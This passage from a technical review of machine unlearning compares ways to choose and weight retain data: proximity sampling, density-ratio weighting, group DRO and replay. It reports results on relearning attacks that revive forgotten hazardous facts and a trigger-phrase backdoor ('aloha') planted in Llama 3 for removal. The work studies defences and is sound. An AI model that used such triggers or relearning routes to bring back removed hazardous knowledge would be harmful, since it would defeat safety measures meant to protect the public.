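| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Starting method | 30.3 | 61.4 | 32.5 | 71.9 |
| Adding rewards for single tokens | 27.7 | 63.9 | 25.6 | 70.4 |
| Adding a push towards uncertain predictions | 24.0 | 61.6 | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| Adding proximity sampling | 23.7 | 67.7 | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Proximity sampling raised the neighbours' score by about six points with both algorithms, and forgetting barely changed. This is a cleaner test of retain data than the comparison between SUITE and the coarser set, because the forget data stayed the same. With GRPO, though, the sampling mostly restored what KARU's other parts had lost, and the neighbours' final score was slightly lower than with the starting method. It was also more than 16 points lower than with the original model.

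Favouring neighbours did no visible harm elsewhere, since the full method's MMLU scores stayed within half a point of the original model's 63.3. However, setting β too high weakened forgetting. KARU can also favour only those neighbours that the retain pool already contains.

### Whether close retain data brings the forgotten facts back

The main objection to retaining the nearest neighbours is that they may undo the forgetting. They could interfere during unlearning, or revive the forgotten facts if someone later fine-tunes the model on similar data.

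It is easy to put a fact in the wrong set. Peleg and colleagues found that one of the forget questions about Challenger in the earlier dataset asked which NASA centre ran the shuttle programme, a fact they thought the model should keep. The opposite mistake, putting a fact to be forgotten in the retain set, would make interference certain because it would train the model to answer a question it was supposed to forget. Both mistakes are more likely with close neighbours, so someone has to check those neighbours.

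When the boundary between what to forget and what to retain is in the right place, retain data close to the forget set can make forgetting more thorough. Peleg and colleagues train the model on each retain question together with a forget question of the same format. They pair each sentence-form retain question with the forget question they derived it from. Without this pairing, the share of facts the model still remembered rose from 4% to 40% with gradient difference, from 12% to 28% with NPO and from 36% to 72% with PDU. Retain accuracy rose or fell by only a few points. Training on two nearly identical questions together, one to answer and one to forget, probably makes it harder for the model to meet both goals by relying on the wording.

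Proximity sampling appears to have a small drawback in KARU's results. After Xu and colleagues added it, the model revealed less in answer to ordinary questions about forgotten people. But its score on adversarial prompts, which try to extract the facts indirectly, rose from 26.8 to 32.5 with PPO and from 31.5 to 34.0 with GRPO. Training on the nearby examples may have left some of the facts indirectly retrievable.

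Later fine-tuning poses a larger danger. Peleg and colleagues took models that had unlearned all four SUITE topics and fine-tuned them on the retain questions used in unlearning, until the models answered more than 90% correctly. The table gives the percentage of forgotten facts each model remembered before and after this fine-tuning.

| Method | Llama | Ministral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 38 → 62 | 36 → 53 | 53 → 57 |
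| NPO | 35 → 51 | 62 → 54 | 43 → 39 |
| PDU | 62 → 66 | 64 → 71 | 38 → 62 |
| JensUn | 8 → 18 | 20 → 45 | 4 → 20 |
| JensUn++ | 8 → 11 | 0 → 23 | 10 → 12 |

Most models recovered some of the facts, though none returned to the 88% to 95% that the original models knew. This is a much harsher treatment than a retain term, since no forget loss counteracts it. The experiment also has no comparison with distant text, so it can't show that the text's closeness to the forget set caused the recovery. Wu and colleagues' relearning attack with school science questions lacks the same comparison.

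The BLUR benchmark ranked fine-tuning data by how closely its topic matched the forgotten material, and reported that closer topics revive more of it. But its datasets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used the same number of updates for every dataset and recorded the highest recovery at any point. Most of the advantage of close topics then disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler revived the forgotten answers about as well as passages about Harry Potter did.

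They then tested whether similar topic or similar sentence form does more to restore forgotten answers. After a model had unlearned ten TOFU authors, they fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions and checked whether it would again give those authors' full names. One set asked other questions about the same authors and often included the forgotten names. The other asked for the full names of different authors from the retain set. The questions about different authors restored the forgotten names more under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on other authors' names brought the forgotten names back, while no amount of fine-tuning on the same authors' other details did.

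Avoiding close topics in the retain set seems to give little protection against relearning. Sentence-form neighbours are harder to decide on, because they are the most useful retain data in Chang and Lee's results but the most dangerous data for later fine-tuning in these results.

The two findings may have the same cause. A model can stop giving an author's name by suppressing the whole pattern "The author's full name is ...". This damages its answers to every question of that form, and later training on the pattern restores the forgotten names along with the rest. If so, sentence-form neighbours belong in the retain set during unlearning, where they penalise the shortcut while the forget loss is still active. The pairing results fit this explanation, as does the small recovery of the Llama and Qwen models after JensUn++. However, Ministral's rise from 0% to 23% shows that including these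 neighbours doesn't remove the risk of recovery.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues address the shortcut by paraphrasing the forget questions before unlearning, so that no single pattern covers them all. In their experiments this suppressed relearning, sped up forgetting and reduced the loss of general ability. A developer who did the same would probably need fewer sentence-form neighbours, but would still need retain questions about the same entity, because rephrasing a question about the disaster doesn't help the model distinguish it from the shuttle's other flights.

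## The case for weighting retain data to match intended use

In the KARU setting described above, the tenth of the retain pool closest to the forget set supplied about 22% of the retain examples. A developer can use distance from the forget set to find close examples, but whether their share should be 12%, 22% or 60% depends on how much performance on them matters compared with everything else the model does.

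Training on examples from q with weights w(x) amounts to training on a distribution proportional to w(x)q(x), so any choice of weights implies a target distribution. In the third approach, the developer first states the target distribution p explicitly and then calculates the weights that make the retain pool match it.

Suppose a hospital and a software company both remove the same hazardous virology from the same model. Ordinary virology makes up 5% of the questions hospital staff ask and almost none of those at the software company, so forgetting introductory virology would hurt the hospital far more. But both have the same forget set, and therefore the same nearest neighbours to that set, so the retain set must take account of use to treat the two cases differently.

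### The identity and its conditions

The calculation rests on a short piece of algebra. For inputs that one can list, the average loss under the target distribution is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\ell(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[w(x)\,\ell(x)]$$

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. In the earlier example, neighbours made up 0.5% of the pool and 2% of the target, so each had a weight of four. If unlearning raises the retain loss to 1 on neighbours and leaves it at 0 elsewhere, the plain average over the pool is 0.005. The weighted average is 0.02, which is the true average loss in use.

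The middle step multiplies and divides by q(x), so q(x) must be above zero wherever p(x) is. If the pool contains nothing on a protected subject, reweighting can't make up for the gap. Setting ℓ(x) to 1 everywhere also shows that the weights must average 1 over the pool, which the developer can use to check estimated weights.

The loss on a given input must also be the same in the pool as in use. This is the covariate shift assumption, under which the inputs differ between training and use but the correct output for each input doesn't. A matching loss always satisfies it because it treats the original model's output as correct. An answer-fitting loss satisfies it only if the pool's answers are the ones users should get. For example, an old news article may name a country's former leader as its current one, and giving that article more weight would reinforce the mistake.

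A developer can multiply each example's loss by its weight, or draw examples with probability proportional to their weights and then weight their losses equally. Both methods update the model in the same direction on average. The weights can also be used in testing, where weighted accuracy on pool questions estimates accuracy in use.

### When weighting helps

Weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the loss in use, but it doesn't always produce a better model. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when weighting improves the model. He studied cases, such as surveys, where the sampled inputs differ from those of the whole population. He fitted the models by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable.

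With a very large sample, the best weights depend on whether the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution of outputs for every input. Equal weights are best if it is, and the density ratio p(x)/q(x) is best if it is not. With a moderate sample, the best weights lie between these two, and Shimodaira chose them by minimising an estimate of the expected loss.

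Suppose a model must give the same constant answer to two kinds of input, whose correct outputs are 0 and 1. If 90% of the retain pool is the first kind, the constant with the smallest squared error is 0.1. If the two kinds are equally common in use, the best constant is 0.5, and training on the pool will reach it only if the examples are weighted to match. A model that can answer each kind separately will learn 0 and 1 from either mixture, so it doesn't need the weights.

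Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof of the general case. Let θ* be the parameters that give the true distribution of outputs. For any input x and any other parameters θ,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(Y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(Y\mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big) \ge 0$$

Since θ* is at least as good as θ on every input, it is at least as good on any average over inputs. θ* is therefore a best set of parameters for both the pool and the target. Weighting doesn't change this, and it makes the estimate noisier because the estimate then depends on fewer examples.

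Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples. They proved that for a broad class of correctly specified models, no method can beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Its excess loss on the target shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

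where n is the number of training examples, and the Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T measure how sharply training inputs and target inputs respectively pin down the parameters. The loss is large when the target depends on parameters that the training data says little about. Weighted maximum likelihood is optimal only in certain cases where the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues also argue that modern models are flexible enough to count as approximately correct, which would leave the weights little to do.

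Their argument doesn't fully apply to unlearning. With a matching loss, the original model has zero retain loss under any weights, but it also still encodes the forget set. Unlearning needs parameters that satisfy both terms of the objective, and the damage to virology and to the shuttle questions suggests that current methods don't find them. If forgetting has to damage some other knowledge, the weights affect which knowledge is damaged.

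Suppose two changes to a model would make it forget the hazardous material equally well. One raises the retain loss on ordinary virology by 0.5, and the other raises the loss on history by 0.02. In a general pool with 0.1% virology and 5% history, the virology change adds 0.0005 to the average retain loss and the history change adds 0.001, so unweighted training favors the virology change. If the hospital's questions are 5% virology and 0.5% history, the same changes add 0.025 and 0.0001, so training weighted to match those questions would favor the history change.

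This makes the misspecified case the closer analogy and the best theoretical reason to weight retain data by intended use. It is only an analogy because Shimodaira's theorem concerns a model fitted to the best available parameters, whereas unlearning usually stops after a short run of updates.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

Nobody can write down p(x) or q(x) for ordinary text. Density ratio estimation avoids the problem by estimating the ratio directly from two samples. The most common way is to train a classifier:

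1. Collect $n_p$ inputs from the target and $n_q$ from the pool.
2. Train a classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that input x came from the target sample.
3. Convert this probability into odds, c(x)/(1 − c(x)).
4. Multiply the odds by $n_q/n_p$ to correct for the sizes of the two samples.

The last two steps follow from Bayes' rule. Among the combined examples, an ideal classifier's odds at x are the expected number of target examples there divided by the expected number of pool examples:

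$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} = \frac{n_p\,p(x)}{n_q\,q(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{n_q}{n_p}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

Say the developer has 1,000 target queries and 9,000 pool texts, and the classifier gives one pool text a 0.5 probability of coming from the target. Texts like this are equally numerous in the two samples, but the pool sample is nine times as large, so they must be nine times as common in the target. The text therefore gets a weight of 9. A probability of 0.1 gives a weight of 1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a weight of about 0.09.

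The classifier has to give accurate probabilities, not just rank the texts correctly. In this example, raising the output from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the weight from 81 to 171, and weights this large can make training depend on a handful of texts. The developer should calculate weights for texts that the classifier didn't train on, because a classifier that has memorised its training texts will assign nearly all of them to the right sample with great confidence. Both samples also need the same format. Otherwise the classifier can separate users' questions from encyclopaedia passages by their punctuation, and the weights will reflect style instead of subject.

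Two alternatives do not need a classifier. Kernel mean matching weights the pool examples so that their weighted averages match the target's across a large family of features. Least-squares importance fitting fits a function of x to the true ratio by minimising the squared error, expressed in a form that a developer can estimate from the two samples.

### Restoring a group after uneven deletions

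When the inputs fall into known groups, the developer can calculate each group's weight without estimation by dividing its share of the target by its share of the pool. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applied this to requests to delete personal data. If most requests come from one group, the remaining data contains fewer examples of that group, and the model becomes less accurate on the group's other members.

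Here, p has the group shares of the training data before the deletions, and q is the data that remains. Each remaining example gets a weight equal to its group's original share divided by the group's current share, and the method samples examples in proportion to these weights. In one experiment, deletions cut the share of blond men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, from 0.8% to 0.1%. Each remaining photograph of a blond man would get a weight of about eight.

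De Min and colleagues tested the weights on three image collections and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The image tasks were to recognise blond hair in CelebA, estimate age in FairFace, and tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds. The deleted images showed African Americans in their twenties in FairFace and waterbirds photographed on land in Waterbirds. The table shows the percentage of new examples from the affected group that each model classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

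| Dataset | Share of group deleted | Original model | Retrained, equal weights | Retrained, group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 50% | 40.6 | 34.4 | 41.3 |
| CelebA | 90% | 41.1 | 25.4 | 35.9 |
| FairFace | 50% | 71.2 | 58.7 | 69.6 |
| FairFace | 90% | 69.0 | 37.1 | 53.9 |
| Waterbirds | 50% | 56.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Waterbirds | 90% | 55.9 | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| MultiNLI | 50% | 59.3 | 50.8 | 58.8 |

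With half of the group deleted, weighting recovered all or nearly all of the loss on every dataset except Waterbirds. Overall accuracy on CelebA was within 0.1 points of 95.9% in all three models, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed both the loss and the recovery.

Waterbirds had only 56 training examples in the affected group. With 90% of them removed, the weights made the network train repeatedly on the few that remained, and De Min and colleagues attribute the small size of the gain to overfitting. Even the gain with 50% removed is well within the variation between runs.

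These models were retrained from scratch, but the researchers also added the weights to the retain loss of methods that edit an existing model. SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs away from the original's on the forget set and keeps them close on the rest, improved from 35.9% to 43.0% on the affected CelebA group and from 61.3% to 70.2% on the FairFace group. But L1-sparse, which fine-tunes on the remaining data while pushing parameters towards zero, fell from 69.4% to 67.0% on FairFace.

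Weighting also raised accuracy on the deleted examples. On CelebA, a model retrained with equal weights classified 31.3% of them correctly, and one retrained with group weights classified 39.7% correctly, close to the original model's 41.9%. Neither retrained model saw the deleted photographs, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that forgetting failed. The weighted model used the remaining photographs to relearn how to recognise blond men in general. That is the desired result when people withdraw their own data, but it would be a failure if the developer wanted to remove that skill.

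For comparison, De Min and colleagues retrained a model with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-off group. The retrained model scored 63.1% on the affected CelebA group, far above the original model, but on FairFace group DRO lowered overall accuracy from 57.2% to 51.4%. Weighting by original shares kept the model's behaviour closer to the original's.

This is the most direct evidence that weights of the form p/q can protect abilities during unlearning. However, the experiments used classifiers with known groups, while a developer weighting a language model's retain data would usually have to estimate the ratio from text.

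### Density ratios applied to the model's outputs

Other researchers have used density ratios for unlearning, but not to weight the retain loss. They estimate how deletion should change the distribution of a model's outputs, then adjust the outputs.

Kong and Alfeld (2022), in *Approximate Data Deletion in Generative Models*, did this for models that generate samples such as images. If N training examples include N′ to be deleted, they estimate the ratio of the remaining data's distribution to the full data's distribution as

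$$\hat\rho(x) = \frac{N}{N-N'}\cdot\frac{1-f(x)}{1+f(x)}$$

Here f(x) is a classifier's probability that x is one of the deleted examples. The fraction differs from ordinary odds because the remaining examples belong to both sets being compared, so the classifier's training data must include them twice. If the developer deletes 100 of 1,000 examples, the ratio is about 1.11 for an output unlike any of the deleted examples and 0 for an output found only among them.

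The method then draws outputs from the unchanged model and keeps each with a probability proportional to its ratio. Kong and Alfeld also use the average logarithm of the ratio to test whether a model has had particular data deleted. For complicated data such as images, they warn that the simple classifier may be inadequate, and they train a neural network to estimate the ratio another way.

Their ratio is at most N/(N − N′), which is close to 1 when few examples are deleted. The ratio between users' queries and a general retain pool has no such limit, so weighting by intended use is a harder estimation problem.

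Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, brought the idea to language models. They freeze the original model and train a small classifier to tell retain examples from forget examples. When the model writes its next token y after the text x, the method adjusts the probabilities to

$$\hat p(y\mid x) \propto p(y\mid x)^{1/T}\,f(x,y)$$

The classifier's output f(x,y) estimates the probability that the text and token belong with the retain data. The "tilt" multiplies the original model's probabilities by this estimate. A temperature T above 1 flattens those probabilities first, so that the classifier can outweigh a high probability that the model gives to memorized text. The classifier has 2.65 million parameters, about 0.03% as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model it adjusts.

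The classifier needs a correction for sample sizes here as well. A forget set is usually a tiny part of the training data, and developers usually train the classifier on the whole forget set and only a sample of the retain data. Let γ be the forget set's true share of the data and μ its share of the classifier's training examples. Block and colleagues show that the ratio of the retain distribution to the full distribution is

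$$r(z) = \left[\,1-\gamma+\gamma\cdot\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1-f_\mu(z)}{f_\mu(z)}\,\right]^{-1}$$

where $f_\mu$ is the ideal classifier for the sampled data. For example, suppose the forget set is 5% of the data, but the classifier trains on equal numbers of forget and retain examples. An output of 0.5 then means that a text is equally common in both distributions, and the formula correctly gives a ratio of 1. Without the correction, the method would halve the text's probability relative to a text that was certain to belong with the retain data. With the correction, the reduction is only 5%. The developer has to know γ, though, which is difficult when the knowledge to be removed is scattered through a huge training corpus.

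Block and colleagues tested their method on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They measured forgetting with a statistical test against a retrained model, where a higher p-value means the two models are harder to tell apart. When 5% of the authors had to be forgotten, their method had a p-value of 0.914, compared with 0.793 for NPO. Its answers about retained authors, real authors and general facts had a combined word-overlap score of 0.900, compared with 0.948 for the original model and 0.713 for NPO.

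The density ratio alone didn't produce this result. With the temperature T set to 1, so that only the density ratio acted, the forgetting score was 0.000 and the overlap score was 0.936. Forgetting was best at T = 2.5, and the score fell to 0.458 at T = 3. Block and colleagues prove that small classifier errors do little harm to the retain distribution but can leave much of the material meant to be forgotten in place when the model had memorised it with high confidence.

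The flattening has a downside that word overlap doesn't measure. The average probability the model gave to correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.991 to 0.415, even though its generated answers stayed almost the same. This drop matters little to a developer who always takes the most probable token, but a retain loss that matches the original probabilities would measure it as a large change.

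### Who loses under each target distribution

The identity holds for any p that the pool covers, so the developer still has to choose one. That p should exclude inputs whose answers the model is meant to forget. If 0.2% of logged queries are requests for hazardous knowledge, a retain loss weighted to match the logs would help preserve the model's answers to them. But a crude filter that drops every query mentioning a virus would also remove ordinary virology from p, so the weighted loss would not protect it.

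Deployment logs are the most direct evidence of intended use. They record what people ask, in their own words, and give the developer the target sample that a classifier needs. But weighting by logs disadvantages people who ask rarely or haven't started using the model yet. If speakers of a small language send 0.1% of the queries, losing every correct answer for them lowers average accuracy only as much as losing one in a hundred for a group that sends 10%. Logs also give a student's idle question about poisons the same weight as a doctor's urgent one. People who stopped using the model because it served them badly will be missing from recent logs.

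A list of protected uses lets the developer account for the stakes of each use. The hospital could reserve 10% of p for emergency medicine even if only 1% of questions concern it, and then weight each group by its target share divided by its pool share. Users can see and dispute such a list, but they can't do that with weights hidden in a sampling script. The approach disadvantages uses that nobody listed, which is the same weakness of hand-picked retain data that made general text attractive. Raising one group's share also reduces what is left for the others.

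For a developer who wants to reproduce a retrained model, the natural choice of p is the distribution of the training data minus the forget set. A random sample of the remaining data then already follows p, so every weight is 1. The sample may not need to be large. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* that, for models fitted by least squares, a method that uses the original model, the forget set and a small sample of the remaining data can reach the best possible worst-case error for that information.

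This choice disadvantages people whose needs are rare in the training data and groups that many deletion requests come from. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, point out that deletions change the data's distribution whenever they remove a larger share of one part of the data than of the whole. Suppose one region supplies 200 of 1,000 records and all 100 deletion requests come from there. Its share of the data falls from 20% to 11%. Such imbalances are realistic. De Min and colleagues cite earlier research in which 44.4% of requests to remove news pages concerned professional wrongdoing or crime, and wealthier and more educated people were more likely to make requests.

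Guo and Cao accept the shifted distribution as the correct target. Their method takes smaller steps to approximate the retrained model more closely, without importance weights. De Min and colleagues reject that target and restore the original group shares. Both positions make sense for personal data, where the dispute is whether other members of a group should be disadvantaged by the deletions. When the aim is to remove a topic, restoring its original share would counteract the forgetting.

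A developer can also mix these targets. If half of p comes from the general pool and half from intended use, the weight becomes

$$w(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{q(x)}$$

A text that would have had a weight of 9 now gets 5, and no text gets less than 0.5. Uses missing from the logs therefore keep some protection, as long as the pool contains them. At the hospital, where virology is 5% of use and 0.1% of the pool, the mixture would make virology about 2.6% of the retain loss. That is 26 times its share under equal weights, but about half its share of the questions staff ask.

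## The case for weighting retain data by the damage it suffers

When weights are based on intended use, an input's weight depends only on how common it is. If neighbours make up 2% of a model's use, they get 2% of the weight in the retain loss, whether unlearning barely affects the model's performance on them or ruins it. A developer can instead measure or predict how much unlearning changes the model's behaviour on each kind of retain example, and give the most weight to the kinds it damages most, however rare they are.

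Part of the appeal is fairness, since a nurse who gets a wrong answer about a common virus is not helped by the correct answers other people get about history. Weighting by damage also avoids wasting weight on retain examples that unlearning does not damage, which need no protection. A developer can measure damage without knowing who will use the model, by comparing the original and updated models on some examples.

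### How the lowest average damage can fall on a few

A model with two parameters shows the problem with weighting by frequency. Ordinary queries, which are 98% of use, depend only on the first parameter. Neighbours, the other 2%, depend only on the second. To forget, the developer must change the parameters by amounts a and b that add up to 1. The damage to each group is half the square of the change to its parameter. With retain weights w₁ for ordinary queries and w₂ for neighbours, which also add up to 1, training solves

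$$\min_{a,b}\; w_1\frac{a^2}{2} + w_2\frac{b^2}{2} \quad\text{subject to}\quad a+b=1$$

Substituting b = 1 − a and setting the derivative to zero gives w₁a = w₂b, so a = w₂ and b = w₁. Each group's parameter changes by an amount equal to the other group's weight.

| Weight on neighbours | Damage to ordinary queries | Damage to neighbours | Average damage in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.48 | 0.0098 |
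| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.026 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Weights of 0.98 and 0.02 match the frequencies and change the parameters by 0.02 and 0.98. This minimises the average damage by placing almost all the harm on the neighbours. Equal weights change both parameters by 0.5, which cuts the neighbours' damage by about three-quarters but makes the average nearly 13 times as high.

The frequency weights give a much lower average loss, but average loss doesn't measure how many answers are wrong. If the model starts to answer wrongly once damage passes 0.2, 2% of queries lose their correct answers under the frequency weights and none do under the equal weights. If it starts at 0.1, every query loses its correct answer under the equal weights. Spreading the damage therefore makes most sense when small amounts of it don't change the model's answers. Block and colleagues' results suggest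 that this can happen, since their model's answers hardly changed even though the correct ones became much less probable.

The example assumes that the groups share no parameters, that damage grows at the same rate for both, that training finds the exact minimum, and that changing either parameter helps forgetting equally. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because neighbours resemble the forget set, and changing the parameter they depend on probably removes more of the unwanted knowledge. Suppose the ordinary queries' parameter, a, is only a tenth as useful for forgetting as the neighbours' parameter, b, so that the requirement becomes 0.1a + b = 1. Equalising the damage then means changing both parameters by 0.91, which causes damage of 0.41 to every query. With frequency weights, the neighbours would suffer damage of 0.50 and ordinary queries almost none. Equalising would therefore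 reduce the neighbours' damage by less than a fifth while badly hurting the other 98% of queries.

### The minimax objective and group DRO

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which weights would equalise the damage. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) finds them during training, by minimising the loss under the worst weighting within an allowed set. If the developer divides the retain data into groups and allows any mixture of them, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst-off group. The unlearning objective becomes

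$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_g}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

where q_g is the distribution of retain examples in group g. This is a minimax objective, because it minimises a maximum. The tiers in SUITE, from facts about the shuttle Challenger to distant events, could serve as groups.

A widely used algorithm for this kind of problem comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who developed it for ordinary training. It keeps a weight v_g for each group and repeats three steps:

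1. Pick a group and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η is a step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

A group's weight grows exponentially while its loss stays high. In the first version of the two-parameter example, we start from the frequency weights, set η to 1, and repeatedly apply step 2 to both groups and solve for the parameters again. The neighbours' weight rises from 0.02 to 0.032, then to 0.050, and keeps rising until it reaches 0.5, where the two groups are damaged equally. Reweighting adds little computation; Sagawa and colleagues measured a running time less than 5% longer than that of ordinary training.

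The choice of retain loss affects what the algorithm protects. A loss that matches the original model's outputs measures damage directly. With an answer-fitting loss, a group that the original model already answered badly has a high loss even if unlearning hasn't damaged it, so group DRO would upweight that group and teach the model new facts. Subtracting the original model's loss on each group would avoid this.

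Fixed weights can't always produce the minimax solution. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights does so when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, as in the two-parameter example). Neural network losses aren't convex, so the result can fail for them. They give a case with two data points and one parameter, where a compromise value keeps the worse loss to 0.6. Minimizing any fixed weighting of the two losses instead gives a value that fits one point well and leaves a loss of 1.0 on the other. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the minimax problem first.

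Adaptive weights also did better in their experiments. On MultiNLI's sentence pairs, accuracy on the worst group was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% when every group had the same fixed weight, and 77.7% with group DRO. On CelebA's photographs, the fixed weights did much better, at 83.3%, but still trailed group DRO's 88.9%.

Group DRO needs the groups in advance, so it can't protect a group that nobody thought to define. Applying DRO to single examples avoids this problem, but the retain example that unlearning damages most may state a fact the model is supposed to forget. As the model forgot that fact, the example's loss and therefore its weight would rise, and the retain term would increasingly work against the forget term. Averaging over a group reduces the influence of such an example, though a developer would still have to check the groups closest to the forget set.

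### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

Group DRO does little when a network can fit all its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers on Waterbirds and CelebA and a language model on MultiNLI. They varied the regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training examples, by using a large penalty on parameter size (an L2 penalty) or stopping training early. The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

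| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

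With standard settings, the networks correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Training loss was therefore close to zero, which left group DRO no high-loss group to give more weight, and the poor results on new examples came from overfitting. Regularisation stopped the networks from fitting every training example. Ordinary training then had low accuracy on the rare group, while group DRO raised that accuracy with a modest drop in the average. On CelebA with a strong regularisation penalty, average accuracy was 93.5% with group DRO and 95.8% without. The drop can be larger, as it was in De Min and colleagues' FairFace experiment.

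Unlearning already has some of this regularisation, because the runs are usually short and the forget loss keeps pushing the model away from a perfect fit to the retain data. But a small retain set is easy to memorise. In SUITE, NPO with an answer-fitting loss taught the Llama model the retain set's answers, but its accuracy on fresh questions at the same distance fell. A minimax term computed on those retain questions would have shown little or no damage. The developer could guard against this by setting the group weights from examples that the model doesn't train on.

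Small groups are the easiest to overfit, and Sagawa and colleagues offer another remedy for this. They add C/√n_g to each group's loss before picking the group with the highest loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. A tier of 25 neighbours would have C/5 added to its loss, and a group of 1,000 general passages would have about C/32 added. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

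### Replaying the examples that the next update would hurt

A developer can also estimate the harm of an update before making it. The idea comes from continual learning, in which a model learns from a stream of new data and tends to forget what it learned earlier. A common defence is to store some old examples and mix a few of them into each new batch. Most methods pick these at random. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, pick those that the next update would damage most:

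1. Compute the update that the new batch alone would cause, giving temporary parameters θᵛ.
2. Draw a random set of candidates from the stored examples.
3. Score each candidate by its increase in loss, ℓ(x;θᵛ) − ℓ(x;θ).
4. Discard the temporary parameters, and make the real update on the new batch together with the highest-scoring candidates.

In their main experiments, they drew 50 candidates and kept 10. They reason that an update leaves the model's performance on some old examples unchanged or even improves it, so "retraining on them is wasteful".

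On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method reached 47.6% accuracy with 100 stored examples per class, compared with 41.3% for random replay. Forgetting, the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, was 17.4 points instead of 23.3. With only 20 stored examples per class, the gain in accuracy shrank to about two points and forgetting barely changed, probably because a small store leaves the method little to choose from.

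The examples most at risk often resembled the new ones. In a version that generates old examples instead of storing them, learning to tell handwritten 8s from 9s posed the greatest risk to similar-looking images of other digits. Aljundi and colleagues had expected this, because a 4 or a 7 can share strokes with a 9 but needs a different answer. Neighbours of a forget set are in much the same position, since they share features with the forget questions but the model should retain its answers to them.

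To use the method in unlearning, a developer would replace the new batch's update with the forget update. For gradient ascent, a short calculation shows which examples score highest. Let g_f be the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget set and g_x the gradient on a retain example. An ascent step of size α moves the parameters by αg_f, which changes the retain example's loss by approximately

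$$\ell(x;\theta+\alpha g_f)-\ell(x;\theta)\;\approx\;\alpha\, g_x\cdot g_f$$

The damage is largest for examples whose gradients point the same way as the forget set's, while examples with opposite gradients improve. The approximation doesn't work for a matching loss at the start of unlearning, because the gradient of that loss is zero there. Trying the update and measuring the loss, as in the steps above, still works.

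The method can only choose from randomly drawn candidates, which limits how much it can help rare neighbours. If neighbours make up 0.5% of the retain pool, a set of 50 candidates includes at least one about 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for ten examples drawn at random. So the method could bring neighbours into roughly four times as many updates, provided they are the worst affected, but most updates would still contain none. The evidence also comes from small image classifiers learning new classes, and a language model that is forgetting may behave differently.

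### Weights and retain sets chosen by influence

Two recent methods for language models choose or weight retain data by influence, which is how much training on one example changes the loss on another. Both methods estimate influence by comparing gradients.

Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, wanted a method that works with very little data. They trained Llama 3 on ordinary instructions mixed with examples in which a trigger phrase, such as "aloha", led to a science-fiction answer unrelated to the question. They then tried to remove this habit with about 40 forget examples and 120 retain examples. Before unlearning, RapidUn gives each retain example a score:

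$$S_r(x) = \text{influence of } x \text{ on other retain examples} \;-\; \text{influence of } x \text{ on forget examples}$$

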